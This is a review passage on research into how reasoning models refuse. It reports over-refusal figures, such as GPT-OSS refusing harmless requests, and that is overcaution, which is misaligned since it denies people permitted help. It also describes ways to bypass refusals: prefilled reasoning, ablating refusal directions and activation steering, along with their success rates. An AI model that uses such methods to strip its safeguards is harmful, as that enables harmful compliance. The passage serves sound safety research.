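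GPT-OSS can also switch between complying and refusing when someone else writes the opening of its reasoning. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, openings that argued against harmless requests made the model refuse all seven. Openings that argued for forbidden requests made it comply with six of the ten it had otherwise refused, and with five of ten in a repeat. The samples are tiny, but the effect in both directions suggests that the written reasoning partly determines whether this model refuses.

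### A verdict that is readable in advance

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, present the main evidence against that view. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. For each model they trained a linear classifier on the activation at the first token of the chain to predict whether the model would refuse in its final answer.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across harmful and harmless prompts. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. A control given only the first token, without the activation, did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply at the end of the prompt, where researchers look for a refusal direction in ordinary chat models.

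A verdict can be predictable from an activation before it is settled. If the activation records that a request is plainly harmful, it will predict a refusal even in a model that refuses only after reasoning about the harm. The classifier's accuracy also includes every clear-cut case, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected cases where chains led to different verdicts. GPT-OSS's verdict can therefore be predictable on most prompts and still depend on the chain for a minority of difficult ones.

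Ri and colleagues ran two further tests that measure more directly what the chain contributes. In the first, they cut chains at 20%, 40% and so on, sampled eight answers from each cut, and computed $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. One refusal in eight gives 0.44. The average was below 0.2 after 20% of the chain. The description suggests that the models answered straight from the shortened chain. If so, the result shows that a model's answers are already largely consistent at that point, but they could be just as consistent in the opposite direction by the end.

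In the second test, the researchers looked for reversals, where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Three frontier models labelled each sentence of the chains as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither, and the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each reversal. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained a reversal. Between 71% and 92% of reversals had no significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters came when the probability of either refusing or complying was already at least 95%.

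GPT-OSS wrote the fewest reversals, 0.32 per chain, compared with 1.20 for Qwen3 and 1.43 for Olmo. But a larger share of its reversals had a real effect, 28% (0.09 per chain) compared with about 8% for Qwen3 and 13% for Olmo. This mildly supports the idea that policy training ties the answer more closely to the reasoning.

### Removing a direction

Since the decision to refuse depends partly on the chain of thought, a refusal direction might sit at the end of the prompt, within the chain, or both. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated a direction at each location. They compared prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, all from the same set of harmful and borderline prompts. This isolates refusal better than the usual comparison between harmful and harmless requests. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity.

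They ablated each direction and measured the results on 487 held-out prompts, counting a prompt as refused if its answers scored below 0.4 on average. They also reported the average compliance score on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused.

| Model | Refused, no ablation | Refused, chain direction removed | Refused, end-of-prompt direction removed | Score on the 24 prompts, chain direction removed | Score on the 24 prompts, end-of-prompt direction removed |
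|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Ablation increased harmful compliance in every model. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation works less reliably in these models than in ordinary chat models, but they didn't run the same test on ordinary chat models. Their conclusion fits the scores on the 24 prompts but not those on the larger set, where few refusals remained. The 24 prompts are also the ones where ablation is most likely to fail, since no model ever answered them.

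GPT-OSS was no harder to ablate than Qwen3-8B, which scored almost the same on the 24 prompts even though it had no deliberative alignment or reinforcement learning of its own. Any resistance these models have to ablation may therefore come simply from writing a chain of thought.

Some of the apparent resistance in GPT-OSS came from broken output. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the end-of-prompt direction, about 40% of the model's attempts on the 24 prompts never finished, often because the chain fell into a loop or gibberish. They scored these attempts as zero, and almost all the answers that did finish were highly compliant. This partly agrees with *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, in which an end-of-prompt direction barely worked on GPT-OSS and a chain direction worked only by breaking the output. But with the chain direction of Yamaguchi and colleagues, only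 4% of attempts failed to finish. The two studies disagree about whether removing one direction can stop this model's refusals and leave it coherent. The more successful result calls for some caution because the judge that scored the answers was itself a copy of GPT-OSS-20B.

Removing the chain direction also made the models less capable. Scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had seen almost no loss on MMLU. Yamaguchi and colleagues read this as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, because answering a multiple-choice question takes one token, while a competition problem can take thousands, and a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause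 a reasoning error.

### Steering with the chain kept, removed or rewritten

These ablations changed the chain and the answer together. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and steered it away from refusal, using a difference in means from the end of the user's instruction. They varied only what happened to the chain:

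| Steering | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

A direction computed at the end of the chain did little better with the original chain in place, reversing 43%.

The second row is evidence that written reasoning makes refusal more resistant to steering. The model's earlier reasons for refusing remain in its context while it writes the answer, and they often outweigh the change to its activations. An ordinary chat model has no such text. The last row shows that refusal also depends on this reasoning. A chain of thought written under steering reversed almost half of the refusals in a model that was not being steered, so anything that alters the reasoning text can also alter whether the model refuses.

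The two influences also reinforce each other. If steering and the rewritten chain acted independently, together they should reverse about 1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 68% of refusals, but the observed figure was 94%. This limits the practical value of the resistance, because someone who edits a model's activations would normally let it write its own chain under the same edit, and refusal nearly vanished in that condition.

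Yang and colleagues infer from the 70% that the original chain had been rebuilding the refusal signal. They don't report a control with no chain and no steering, so some of the 70% may be requests that the model would answer without steering if it could not reason first. The rates also varied with the layer at which they steered, and the table appears to give the rate at the best layer for each condition.

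The 94% is surprising given what Yamaguchi and colleagues found in the same model. They also let it write a new chain after ablating its end-of-prompt direction, but its average score on the 24 hardest prompts was only 0.29. The prompts, judges and interventions all differed. Unlike ablation, steering can push the refusal component past zero, towards the values typical of harmless requests.

### The refusal cliff

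In Yang's experiment, the chain of thought supported refusal because the experiment used only requests that the model refuses. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning models that often answer harmful requests fail to detect the harm, or detect it and answer anyway.

Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations to tell refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning chain. They used its output, a probability between 0 and 1, as a refusal score. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. Then it fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which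 resisted harmful requests better, showed little or no drop.

The closing markers are the same in every chain, so the drop in the score must come from how the model processes the earlier text. Yin and colleagues ran each attention head's output through the classifier separately and found a small number of heads, mostly in later layers, that lowered the score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

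The score may not measure refusal alone. The classifier was trained to distinguish harmful requests from everyday conversation, so the high plateau could partly reflect harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found that models encode separately from refusal. If so, the model recognises the harm throughout, but at the end this recognition no longer leads to refusal. The failure is real in either case, because the experiment on attention heads changed the answers as well as the score.

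If a model already recognizes harmful requests, a little training should be enough to restore the link between recognition and refusal. Yin and colleagues subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score for each of about 40,000 training examples, then fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on only the 700 with the largest drops. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama version and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen version. Training on the whole set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%. Accuracy on a hard test of general knowledge fell by one point or less.

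Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short made refusal more common, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues infer. The results probably differ because the two studies used different requests. Reasoning that ends in refusal helps maintain it, while reasoning that ends in favor of answering weakens it, so reasoning by itself seems to have no fixed effect on safety. Yin and colleagues didn't test GPT-OSS, so it is unknown whether deliberative alignment prevents a cliff.

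### Reasoning with and without policy training

Two of these studies, both from 2026, compare models with and without some form of safety reasoning, mostly by their behaviour. None of these studies estimated a refusal direction in the same model before and after deliberative alignment.

Ri and colleagues first isolated the effect of reasoning by running each of their four models with reasoning on and off, 32 times per prompt. The majority verdict stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more requests with reasoning on, both harmful and harmless, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Deliberative alignment is a natural explanation for the difference, since it teaches a model to look for policy violations as it reasons. But none of the four models showed both less harmful compliance and less over-refusal with reasoning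 on, the improvement OpenAI reported for o1.

The same study also tested models before and after training on safety reasoning. STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples whose reasoning refers to written policies, which resembles step 3 of deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning. It cut harmful compliance on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS, raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and cutting over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. Training on reasoning from another source may have displaced the policy reasoning that GPT-OSS already had.

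STAR-1 and a similar method, SafeKey, also made the verdict harder to predict from the first token of the chain, lowering AUROC by 0.11. This drop would be expected if policy reasoning moved part of the decision into the chain, but the number of reversals that affected the answer hardly changed, so the chains did not become more deliberative by that measure. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own reasoning, left the verdict as predictable from the first token as before and made reversals that affected the answer rarer. Who wrote the reasoning used in training may therefore matter as much as what the reasoning is about.

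Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, came closer to the full recipe. They gave seven teacher reasoning models a safety policy and had them write chains of thought and answers. They filtered these examples, removed the policy, and used them to train six ordinary chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which they then trained further with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a general safety classifier, whereas OpenAI uses a judge that is given the policy.

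The students learned to reason about safety but remained inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try received safe ones more than half the time. They then fed each finished answer to both the trained student and its original version, and found that the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token was higher for unsafe answers. They conclude that these answers come from behaviour the student had before the training. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning.

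If the paper's explanation is right, policy training adds a new route to refusal and leaves the original model largely intact underneath, much as representation rerouting does. A simpler explanation is that training may have changed activations most on text that refuses, so any helpful answer, safe or unsafe, still resembles the original model's. The results of the selection method fit this second explanation, because choosing the answer least similar to the original model's also lowered scores on school mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%.
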